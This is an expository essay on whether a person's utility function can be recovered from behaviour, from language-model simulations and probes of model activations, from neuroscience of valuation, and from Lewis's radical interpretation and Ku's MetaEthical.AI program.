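Centaur returns a probability for each possible next response, and Park and colleagues' simulations return answers. Neither returns a utility for each outcome, so an investigator who wants Alice's utility function has to derive it from these outputs. The investigator could, for example, use von Neumann and Morgenstern's method and ask a simulated Alice about lotteries. That would mean choosing the outcomes, the question format, and a rule that connects the simulated Alice's choices to utilities.

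A more accurate simulation would still require those decisions, because it would reproduce any preference reversals and mistakes in the real Alice's answers without showing which answers to trust.

Binz and colleagues come closest to explaining how such a model predicts choices. In one experiment, participants chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated as good or bad. From the data, the language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule predicted the choices much less accurately than Centaur did. The researchers therefore examined the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, and found that people had sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two strategies predicted the choices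 as well as Centaur did.

The result is a short, readable formula with a weight for each expert. But it doesn't show whether people count the ratings because they care about broad approval or because counting saves effort. The weights belong to the reward function in the first case and to the planner in the second.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers can read every variable in a language model whose parameters are public, which they can't do with a person's brain. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. The prompt allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair several times, in both orders, to estimate the probability that a model chooses one outcome over the other.

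They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted probability is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible.

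The fit improved with the size of the language model. In the largest models, preferences were circular for fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent that random choices would produce. The lack of circular preferences is weak evidence of values, since a program that always chose the alphabetically earlier description would have none either. Mazeika and colleagues' results for lotteries are more convincing. In larger models, the utility fitted to a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its possible results, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with the winner of a future election.

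They also used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives, and reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. For each country, they fitted a curve, U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, to the utilities of saving N people. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, saving ten Americans has the same utility as saving one Japanese person, because ln(10) ≈ 2.3. If a is 0.5 for both, the same gap in b gives a rate of a hundred to one. The rate becomes more extreme as the model's choices respond less to the number of lives, so an extreme rate may partly reflect insensitivity to numbers.

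Critics often object that a language model's choices shift with the wording of the question, so the fitted function describes the prompt as much as the model. Averaging over both orders of the options cancels a bias towards the first option, but it also hides that bias. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all 500 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues reply in part that larger models answer variations of the same comparison more consistently. But their results also show that the format matters. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only somewhat more than 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o may also deny valuing some nationalities above others if asked directly.

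All these figures describe models from early 2025 or before. The trend with size suggests that newer models would be more coherent, but training methods have changed since, and each new model needs its own measurements.

### Reading the utilities from the inside

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities in the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They trained a *linear probe*, which uses a weighted sum of the activations for one outcome to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices.

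The probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the choices, but not that the model uses this information to choose. For example, if the model usually chooses options with pleasant descriptions, the probe might be detecting how pleasant a description sounds. An experimenter could test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations along the direction that the probe reads and checking whether the choices change as predicted.

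The researchers trained the probe on the model's choices, so white-box access did not supply the labels. If some of those choices were mistakes, the probe learned to predict the mistakes too.

The result makes it more plausible that a network such as the human brain can represent something like a utility for each outcome without anyone having designed a part for it. It is weak evidence that brains do so, because language models learn from text that people wrote and may have copied a consistent ranking from it. GPT-4o also discounts delayed money hyperbolically, as people tend to, and it could have copied this from the text too.

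Binz and colleagues predicted brain scans of 94 people playing a game better from Centaur's activations than from Llama's. However, the predictions cover brain activity in general and don't identify any of it as a preference.

An investigator with an emulation of Alice's brain could repeat Mazeika and colleagues' procedure. But if most of the choices came from Alice at the shop door, the probe would learn to rate doughnuts above the café, even if she considers every doughnut purchase a lapse.

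## Looking for values inside the brain

If Alice's brain works out how much each lunch is worth to her and then picks the best one, an investigator with an emulation of her brain could read off those values instead of deducing them from what she eats. Some neuroscientists think that monkeys' brains work this way. They have found cells in the *orbitofrontal cortex*, a region just above the eyes, that seem to carry such values.

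### Monkeys choosing between juices

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded single neurons while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. The choices gave an exchange rate between the juices. For example, a monkey that is equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple values grape three times as much. The researchers could then express the value of every offer in drops of apple juice and check whether a neuron's firing rate varied with that value.

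Of 931 neurons, 505 responded differently to different offers. Some responses varied with the value of one particular juice, some varied with the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and others depended only on the taste of the chosen juice. Fewer than 5 per cent of responses depended on where the offers appeared or how the monkey moved.

These are correlations, and the cells might have no influence on the choice. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, tested this by passing electric current through the same region. In one experiment, monkeys saw two offers in turn, and a current of at least 100 microamps during either offer made them favour the other. Applying this current during the second offer also made their choices more erratic. The current seems to have disrupted the valuation of whichever offer was on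 the screen, but it might equally have disrupted the monkey's memory or perception of that offer.

A further experiment tried to raise the values with a weaker current. Neurons for the two juices lie side by side, so an electrode cannot stimulate only one kind. Ballesta and colleagues worked around this using *range adaptation*, these neurons' tendency to spread their firing rates over whatever range of values is on offer. Suppose each kind of neuron can increase its firing rate by up to 20 spikes per second, while grape offers range from 0 to 4 units of value and apple offers from 0 to 10. One unit then corresponds to 5 spikes per second for grape and 2 for apple. A current that adds 2 spikes per second to both should make grape seem 0.4 units better and apple 1 unit better, so the monkey should choose apple more often.

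Over 97 sessions with two monkeys, choices did shift towards the juice with the larger range. The correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was only about 0.34, so much of the variation had other causes. Still, if the current had merely confused the animals, the direction of the shift would be hard to explain. The shift also tended to follow the ranges when the researchers changed them between consecutive sessions without moving the electrode.

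### Choosing without values

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that neural activity correlates with value but doubt that the brain usually represents value. By value they mean a number that an option has regardless of the alternatives, on a single scale for food, money, free time and everything else. They grant that the brain can calculate such numbers when it has to.

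Many choices don't require assigning a value to each option. Someone using the *priority heuristic* compares options on one attribute, such as the worst possible result, and moves on to the next only if the first doesn't decide the choice. This rule reproduces the Allais choices without assigning a value to any gamble. In laboratory studies, people who can choose what information to view tend to compare options one attribute at a time, which one would not expect if they were adding up a total for each option.

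A brain could also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In an *actor-critic* model, one component, the critic, estimates how much reward each situation will bring. The other, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat actions that bring more reward than the critic's estimate. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After training, the actor's weights might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The actor would then always take one of the two best actions, but an investigator who mistook the weights for utilities would conclude that the first, second and fourth actions are worth the same, though they yield 1, 2 and 3 drops.

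Experiments with people provide some support for this kind of learning. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2015) had participants learn which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When later given the choice, participants tended to pick the better of the punishing options over the worse of the rewarding ones. This makes sense if they had learned which option to pick from each pair, but not if they had learned values.

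Hayden and Niv also argue that the neural evidence has other explanations. A valuable offer attracts attention, causes arousal and makes the animal act more vigorously, and each of these affects neural activity. Because most experiments use only a few options, neurons that merely identify juices could by chance appear to rank them. A stricter test would check whether two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice together produce the same response as one that promises 0.2 ml. To their knowledge, nobody had run this test.

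Their last objection is that researchers measure value by preference. To show that a neuron tracks value rather than preference, researchers would need a case where the two differ, but they have no independent measure of value to identify one.

Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, reply that the neurons can provide that measure. Monkeys offered two juices in turn tend to favour the second. They might value a juice more when it comes second, or they might value it the same but make an error when comparing the two. Behaviour can't show which explanation is right. In the recordings, the neurons that encode offer values showed no trace of the bias, which first appeared in activity related to the comparison. Shi and colleagues conclude that the monkeys get less value because of the bias.

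If they are right, looking inside the brain has revealed a mistake that no record of behaviour could show. The conclusion still depends on the label "offer value", which researchers gave to these neurons because their activity matched values inferred from choices. The monkey may also really prefer whatever comes second, with this preference entering at a later stage. Treating the earlier signal as what the monkey wants is a normative assumption, but a more plausible one than most because the same signal also fits choices between juices offered together.

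### Values that depend on the alternatives

A utility function gives each outcome one number, regardless of what else is available. But Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz reported in 1999 that some orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse.

Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013), in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*, explain effects of this kind by *divisive normalisation*, a calculation that also occurs in the visual system. In a simple version, the response to option i is

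r<sub>i</sub> = K × V<sub>i</sub> / (σ + the sum of the values of all options),

where V<sub>i</sub> is the option's value, and K and σ are constants. Let K be 100 and σ be 10. Two options worth 10 and 8 then produce responses of about 35.7 and 28.6, a gap of 7.1. If a third option worth 6 joins them, the responses fall to 29.4 and 23.5, and the gap shrinks to 5.9. With the same amount of random noise in the neurons, the chooser will confuse the two better options more often, although the third option is worse than both.

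Louie and colleagues found such effects in the choices of monkeys and people. Sebastian Gluth and colleagues (2020) failed to replicate the result in people, and *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) finds that divisive normalisation describes human value learning poorly. Evidence from the brain is also mixed. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* (2018) reports normalisation, but only a few studies have looked for it in brain regions associated with value.

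Defenders of value neurons have two replies. In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) found that a neuron's response to one juice usually didn't depend on which other juice was available. And according to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017), changing the range of values on offer changes the neurons' firing but not the monkeys' preferences, so a later stage of the decision must correct for the rescaling. These findings could be compatible with Tremblay and Schultz's if the neurons adapt to the values offered over many trials but don't respond to the alternative in any single trial.

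An investigator who knew the rescaling formula could still recover the values. In the example, 35.7 divided by 28.6 is 1.25, the ratio of 10 to 8, and adding the third option doesn't change that ratio. Rescaling would be a serious problem only if the brain had no menu-independent values to rescale, which Hayden and Niv suspect is the case.

It is also unclear how much choice depends on the orbitofrontal cortex. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off its inner part in rats without changing their economic choices, and had earlier found the same for the outer part. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, severely disrupted mice's choices between juices by switching off the region. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of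 striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure, to make economic choices. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals can do without the region when they have directly experienced the values involved, so another part of the brain must be able to guide those choices.

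### Several systems in one brain

Many psychologists distinguish three systems that influence what an animal does. The *model-based* system predicts the consequences of each action and evaluates them. The *habitual* system stores how well actions have worked in the past and doesn't predict their consequences. The *Pavlovian* system triggers built-in responses, such as approaching food and withdrawing from pain.

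The psychologist Christopher Adams separated the first two systems in 1982. He trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them ill after they ate the pellets. Rats that had pressed the lever 100 times in training then pressed it less, but rats that had pressed it 500 times pressed almost as much as before. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce habits in people through similar overtraining and failed, so the boundary between the systems is harder to find in humans.

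Pavlovian responses can prevent an animal from getting what it wants. In 1986, Wayne Hershberger placed chicks near a food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as fast. A chick could reach the cup only by walking away from it, but the chicks kept running after it.

Suppose all three systems assign numbers to Alice's lunches, and she chooses the option with the highest weighted sum. With invented numbers:

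| System | Café | Doughnuts | Weight when rested | Weight when tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Habitual | 2 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Pavlovian | 0 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

When she is rested, the café scores 6.6 and the doughnuts 6.0, so she chooses the café. When she is tired, the café scores 4.8 and the doughnuts 5.8, so she buys doughnuts. The weighted sum predicts both choices, but if it is her utility function, neither choice is a mistake and her values depend on how well she slept.

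In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the research institute now called MIRI, suggested that people might violate the axioms of rational choice because several systems contribute to their decisions. If people would on reflection reject the habitual and Pavlovian contributions, the model-based system's values could be the utility function that an AI system should use. For Alice, those values are 10 for the café and 6 for doughnuts.

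Treating behaviour as a mistake is easiest to defend when the behaviour is habitual. The habitual system assigns values to actions rather than outcomes, and those values can be out of date. A rat that keeps working for food that now disgusts it is making a mistake under almost any utility function over outcomes.

But people don't always disown their automatic reactions. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in 2013 that much of our reluctance to hurt someone with our own hands comes from the system that stores values for actions. A person might endorse that reluctance even when a calculation of consequences favours causing the harm, and discarding it would then remove one of their moral values. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's objection to preference purification applies here too. The proposal treats one part of a person as the real agent and the rest as interference, and the anatomy does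 not justify this.

The systems may not be separate enough for the proposal to work, either. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) gave people a task in which each first choice usually led to one set of options but sometimes led to another. If the less likely set produced a reward, a habitual learner would repeat the first choice, while a model-based learner would switch, because the other choice was more likely to lead back to the rewarded options. People did some of both. Brain scans showed the same mixture in a signal in the striatum that researchers had associated with habitual learning alone.

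### Wanting and liking

The model-based system also needs a measure of how good its predicted outcomes are. This measure might be how much the animal enjoys them or how strongly it is drawn to them, and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that the two can differ.

Berridge measures *liking* by facial reactions. Rats and human babies lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. *Wanting* is the motivation to get something. Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in the relevant pathways in rats. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when sugar reached their tongues. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels work harder for sweet food but don't appear to like it more. Berridge and Robinson explain addiction as wanting that grows while liking stays the same or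 declines.

In 2013 Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, showed that wanting can even come before liking. Rats learned that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth, and they kept away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time. When the lever reappeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although every squirt they had tasted had been unpleasant.

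Anyone inferring a utility function from Alice's brain must therefore decide which signal to read. Choices mostly reflect wanting, and Hayden and Niv note that neuroeconomic theory and their own argument consider only wanting. Liking is closer to what nineteenth-century economists meant by utility. *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023), a review of studies of people with brain damage, distinguishes the value experienced while consuming a reward from the value anticipated and the value that guides a decision. If Alice wants a doughnut more than she likes it, an assistant that served her wanting would buy it, but one that served her liking might not. Neither her enjoyment nor her cravings are a good guide to what she cares about but will never experience, such as what happens after her death.

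### Many labels for one algorithm

Neuroscientists begin with a good idea of which cells to label "value". Armstrong, by contrast, considers an investigator who can see the whole algorithm but has no labels. Suppose observations feed into two modules, which both feed into a third that selects an action. The investigator could call the first two "beliefs" and "preferences", but swapping the names would leave the structure of the diagram unchanged.

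The investigator could also redraw the boundaries between modules so that "beliefs" and "preferences" only pass observations along and the action selector contains the entire agent. This is the indifferent account of Alice again, and it is simpler to describe because it doesn't require specifying where one module ends and another begins.

Further conditions exclude some of these labellings. Armstrong suggests requiring preferences to change more slowly than beliefs. This would usually prevent the swap, though Alice's belief that fire is hot has probably changed less over her life than her taste in food. Such conditions come from our understanding of what preferences are, and no amount of detail about the algorithm supplies them. (David Lewis and June Ku have proposed formal criteria for choosing the labels.)

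A commenter on Armstrong's argument doubted that the brain must contain anything that could be labelled as preferences. Its algorithm might have parameters a, b, c and d, and the person's preferences might be f(a, b, c, d), a function that only outside observers calculate. Honeybees choosing a nest site, an example Hayden and Niv use for another purpose, show how this could happen. Each scout checks three or four of about 20 features of a site and tries to recruit other bees if the site seems good. The swarm settles on the site that gains support fastest. An observer could describe the swarm as preferring large, sheltered holes, but no bee stores the swarm's ranking.

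Armstrong accepts this, but thinks preferences might still be a natural summary once someone has defined them well. If so, an emulation would be useful because it would provide a, b, c and d. The investigator would have to supply f.

The commenter added that finding a part that looks like preferences would not be enough. A programmer could insert a line that calculates "preferences" and immediately deletes the result, without changing what the program does. A part should therefore be labelled as preferences only if it influences behaviour, and the stimulation experiments in monkeys are evidence that the offer-value neurons do.

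### A test on a known machine

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tested how well neuroscientists' methods recover labels when the correct ones are known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they studied the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. Enthusiasts had reconstructed its circuit from photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

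"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscience methods to a chip running video games. One test disabled a single transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games, but they perform elementary operations that aren't specific to that game, so calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. Other transistors changed their activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in producing brightness. Analyses of the chip's overall activity found some real features, such as the clock signal, but didn't explain how the chip processes information.

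Comparing a brain to a chip is somewhat unfair, partly because brains often keep working after losing a few cells and partly because the researchers had only three fixed behaviours to analyse. The study still shows how easily correlations and lesions lead to a wrong label, even in a machine whose every part is visible. Ballesta and colleagues have better evidence than correlations or lesions, because they predicted which way stimulation would shift choices. However, their prediction concerned two juices on a screen, and inferring how much Alice values honesty would be a large step from there.

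### How close a human emulation is

Nobody can yet examine Alice's brain in this detail. In 1986, biologists published the first nearly complete wiring diagram, or *connectome*, of an animal's nervous system. The animal was a worm with 302 neurons, and researchers still have no model that reproduces everything it does.

In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned it into a simulation in which every neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the other neurons involved in feeding. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fly's visual system that predicted the responses of many types of neuron, but besides the wiring, it required the assumption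 that the circuit's purpose is to detect motion.

Work on mammals is much further behind. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in that tissue while the mouse watched videos, and they trained a network to predict how these neurons would respond to new videos. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons.

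Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex removed during surgery. The data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need nearly 1.7 million petabytes. These methods also slice up the tissue, so they could not scan a living person's brain.

Even a complete map wouldn't directly show much of what an emulation needs, including how strongly each connection acts, how connections change with learning, and how chemicals such as dopamine alter the activity of whole regions. Shiu and colleagues' model gives every neuron the same basic electrical properties and leaves out most of this chemistry. The missing chemistry matters particularly for reading values. The salt-deprived rats began to want what they had avoided because their body chemistry had changed, and a wiring diagram made before the injections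 would not have shown that this was about to happen.

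## Lewis's radical interpretation and Ku's program

Suppose neuroscientists overcame all these obstacles and knew every physical fact about a person. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis asked how far those facts would determine what the person believes and wants. In 2019 June Ku, a philosopher and programmer, published a theory of the same kind, written as computer code.

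### Solving for Karl

Lewis calls the person Karl. The data, P, contain the whole truth about Karl as a physical system, including the charges of his particles, the light and sound he takes in, his physical history and how his states depend on one another. The task is to solve for his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Beliefs and desires come in degrees, and Lewis fixes the zero and the unit of desire arbitrarily, so at best Karl's desires give a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts make it true that Karl wants one thing and not another. He isn't offering a practical method for finding out about Karl.

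The constraints come from what Lewis calls our general theory of persons, a mass of common-sense platitudes about how beliefs and desires relate to evidence and behaviour. He thinks these platitudes define the words "belief" and "desire", so a state that mostly violated them would not be a desire at all. He proposes six principles:

- *Charity.* Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire, by our own lights.
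- *Rationalisation.* Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Of the things he could do at any moment, he does the one with the highest expected utility.
- *Truthfulness.* Karl tries to utter sentences only when they are true, and expects the same of the people he talks to.
- *Generativity.* A finite and preferably simple set of rules yields the meanings of all Karl's sentences.
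- *Manifestation.* Karl normally says what he believes, unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy.
- *Triangle.* Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

The first two matter most for a utility function. Lewis is inclined to use them to work out all of Karl's beliefs and desires before turning to Karl's language, so at first he treats Karl's speech only as more behaviour to explain.

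Lewis's improved version of charity allows for the life Karl has led, whereas a crude version would credit him with our own opinions and tastes. It requires a single way of learning that would take us from our evidence to our beliefs and Karl from his evidence to his. It also requires a single set of basic values that would produce our desires given our beliefs and Karl's given his. If Karl refuses to drink from a clean well because someone told him it was poisoned, he can still share our way of learning and our wish to stay alive. The match need only be approximate, since Karl's training may, for example, have taught him to like raw eel.

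Charity excludes the degenerate accounts of Alice, such as the one on which she hates everything she pursues. But it assumes roughly what everybody wants, so it helps least where Alice's values differ from other people's. Lewis anticipates the complaint that charity relies on our own opinion of what Karl ought to want, and replies by asking whether we should use an opinion we don't hold instead. Armstrong and Mindermann would call charity a normative assumption, whereas Lewis treats it as part of what "desire" means. On either view, the investigator has to add charity to the physical data.

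### When several interpretations fit

Lewis accepts that some questions about Karl have no single answer. One can divide Karl's sentences into meaningful parts in different ways without changing what any whole sentence means. More seriously, there may be no interpretation that satisfies all the constraints perfectly, and several compromises may do about equally well. Lewis's example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Alice's case is similar, because her detour suggests that she prefers the café, while her behaviour at the shop door suggests that she prefers doughnuts.

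Lewis denies that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both satisfy every constraint *perfectly*. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. This reply protects his claim that the answer is unique from any counterexample, but it doesn't identify the missing constraint.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) offers two ways to describe Karl if several interpretations tie for best. We could attribute to him only what they all agree on or, more daringly, everything that any of them attributes to him. The first option resembles returning a set of utility functions and relying only on the comparisons they share. The second could give Karl strong desires both for fame and to avoid it.

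### Karl and others like him

By 1983 Lewis also thought he had been wrong to consider Karl in isolation. Suppose hardware state S in a certain model of pocket calculator means that a particular number is in register 17, but one calculator has a defect that stops S from having its usual effects. Lewis says the number is still in the register whenever that calculator is in state S, because of what S does in normal calculators of the same model. Similarly, if Karl is in the state that plays the role of desiring fame in most people, he might desire fame even if nothing he does suggests it.

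If Lewis is right, a perfect emulation of Alice's brain might not contain enough information to determine her utility function. The investigator would also need to know how similar brain states function in other people, and would have to decide which people are similar enough to count.

Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that the 1974 paper misled many readers, and reconstructs Lewis's mature theory from his later articles and letters. In a simplified version, an interpretation consists of a probability function Pr and a utility function U, both over possible worlds. It fits Karl's state if, for every stream of evidence e he could receive, he would then choose the action with the highest expected U according to Pr(· | e). This includes evidence he never receives, so Karl may fear clowns because he would run if he saw a red nose, even if he never sees one.

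Lewis did not think real people satisfy this condition exactly. He thought we ordinarily take people to have only a modicum of rationality. He also expected many pairs of Pr and U to fit equally well, so he added *principles of humanity* to choose among them. These restrict what someone can intelligibly believe or want, and rule out, for example, a basic craving for a saucer of mud. Lewis never spelled them out in full.

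### The bubble

*Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) gives an example of what could happen without such restrictions. Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and expects this to work.

On a rival explanation, Karl is sure that the world behaves normally only inside a bubble that extends a few hundred miles around him. He wants to be rich in a world like that, but doesn't care whether he is rich or poor in a world that is normal everywhere, so he would still hit the seesaw. If we move all of Karl's beliefs and desires about normal worlds to matching bubble worlds, the rival explanation can account for everything he would ever do.

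The choice between these explanations would matter a great deal to an assistant. One that accepted the second explanation and knew that the real world is normal would conclude that Karl gains nothing from money.

Lewis had sketched this argument himself. Williams shows that it works only on a particular theory of practical rationality, which Lewis rejected, but also finds ways to extend it to other theories. *The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2020) develops a version of Lewis's view that excludes the bubble. In this version, perceptions and intentions get their content from their biological functions, and beliefs and desires get theirs from the interpretation that makes the person most rational overall. Language gets its content last, through social conventions.

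Rationality here is *substantive*, meaning it includes responding well to reasons as well as being consistent. Karl's evidence supports the belief that distant places work like nearby ones, so an interpretation that denies him this belief makes him less rational. In a summary of the book, Williams (2021) acknowledges that the theory adds facts about which beliefs and actions are justified to its basic facts. The theory therefore doesn't derive Karl's desires from physical facts alone.

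Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, suggests a less demanding solution. If Karl's perceptions already represent ordinary spatial relations, his thoughts about space could inherit that content, without any appeal to what he ought to believe. Williams answers in *Reply to Critics* (2021) that the bubble could be large enough to contain everything that Karl and all his ancestors ever perceived. The functions of his perceptions might then fit the bubble's version of space and the ordinary one equally well.

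Williams also considers a creature that behaves exactly like a woman called Sally but runs on a lookup table. He thinks it is no more intelligent than a toaster and has none of her rich beliefs and desires, because an interpretation has to fit the structure of the creature's inner states. If he is right, an investigator couldn't tell from Christiano's table of everything Alice would do whether she wants anything at all. The investigator would have to examine her inner states, as Ku's program does.

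### From brain states to decision states

Ku's program, MetaEthical.AI, is meant to give an AI system an ethical goal. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, which introduces the program, assumes unlimited computing power and complete causal models of the world and of the adult brains in it. A causal model specifies how each variable depends on others, and so what would happen if one changed. Ku wrote the program in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory.

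The first stage is to find the *decision algorithm* that a brain implements. A decision algorithm describes the person in terms of credences (degrees of belief) and preferences. It has a utility function for deciding what to do and *higher-order* utility functions for deciding what to value or how to decide.

The program needs a map m that translates each brain state into a decision state. Let T be the rule that takes a brain state b and an input i to the next brain state, and let D be the corresponding rule for decision states. The map must satisfy

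m(T(b, i)) = D(m(b), i).

On the left, the brain changes and we translate the result, while on the right, we translate the brain's state first and then run the decision algorithm. If both orders always give the same result, the map *commutes* with the brain's dynamics.

This requirement is easy to meet. One could give every brain state a new name and call it a decision state. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* therefore lists four further criteria, and the program picks the algorithm that does best on all of them:

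- *Compression.* The algorithm gives a short description of how the brain's states change.
- *Coherence.* Its beliefs obey the laws of probability, including its beliefs about causes.
- *Instrumental rationality.* It chooses what its utility functions favour, at both the ordinary and the higher-order level.
- *Ambition.* It explains as much as possible, so an algorithm that covers only Alice's blinking won't do.

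Coherence and instrumental rationality do the job of charity in this theory.

### A machine with four states

We can apply these criteria to an invented machine that stands between a left and a right lamp. After each flash, it rolls to one side. Flipping a switch on its back moves the machine between states 1 and 3 or between states 2 and 4. The switch stays in place during a flash.

| State | Next state after a left flash | Next state after a right flash | Rolls | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
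|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Left | Believes left flashed, wants the lit side | Believes right flashed, wants the dark side |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Right | Believes right flashed, wants the lit side | Believes left flashed, wants the dark side |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Right | Believes left flashed, wants the dark side | Believes right flashed, wants the lit side |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | Left | Believes right flashed, wants the dark side | Believes left flashed, wants the lit side |

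Both interpretations commute with the machine's dynamics. Suppose the machine is in state 1 and the right lamp flashes, which puts it in state 2. On the first interpretation, it goes from believing that the left lamp flashed to believing that the right one did, because its rule is to believe that the lamp that flashed did so. On the second, it goes from believing that the right lamp flashed to believing that the left one did, because its rule is to believe that the other lamp flashed. Under each interpretation, its desire stays the same.

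The two also tie on three of the four criteria. Both cover every state, their rules are about equally short, and under both, the machine rolls in every state to the side it wants, given what it believes.

Coherence breaks the tie between the two interpretations, because a coherent believer who has registered a right flash gives "the right lamp flashed" a probability of 1. On the second interpretation, the machine gives it a probability of 0 and makes the same kind of error for all eight combinations of state and flash. Ku's program rules out rescuing this interpretation by saying that the signal from the right lamp means "left", because it treats each piece of sense data as referring to its own occurrence and builds all other meanings from there.

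The program therefore assigns the machine a desire for the lit side in states 1 and 2. A helper who accepted the second interpretation would push it the wrong way. Instrumental rationality rules out a third interpretation, in which the machine has the same beliefs as in the first but the opposite desires, and so always chooses what it wants least.

The criteria are less effective against the account that gives Alice a point for whatever she does. On that account she is perfectly rational, and the four criteria, unlike Lewis's charity, don't restrict what a person may want. Compression might still count against it, but only if an account with ordinary goals describes her brain more briefly, which Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture leaves open.

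### Standards of one's own

Alice may have preferences that she would reject on reflection, so the second stage is to find her *rational utility function*. Ku defines this as the utility function her decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions about what to value, without unrelated distortions of its values.

Ku first tried to extract people's higher-order standards and apply them directly, but came to think brains are too messy for this. The program instead simulates every possible continuation of the person and combines their utility functions with a *social welfare function*, a rule for turning many people's preferences into one. Each continuation's weight depends on how well its decisions meet the person's higher-order standards, how free it is from unrelated distortion, and how likely it is.

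Suppose Alice's standards include taking her health into account, and that we multiply the three factors. Both the numbers and the multiplication are invented for this example.

| Continuation | Meets her standards | Free from distortion | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks about her health and comes to prefer the café | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.243 |
| Carries on as before and prefers doughnuts | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.180 |
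| Undergoes hypnosis and comes to prefer noodles | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 |

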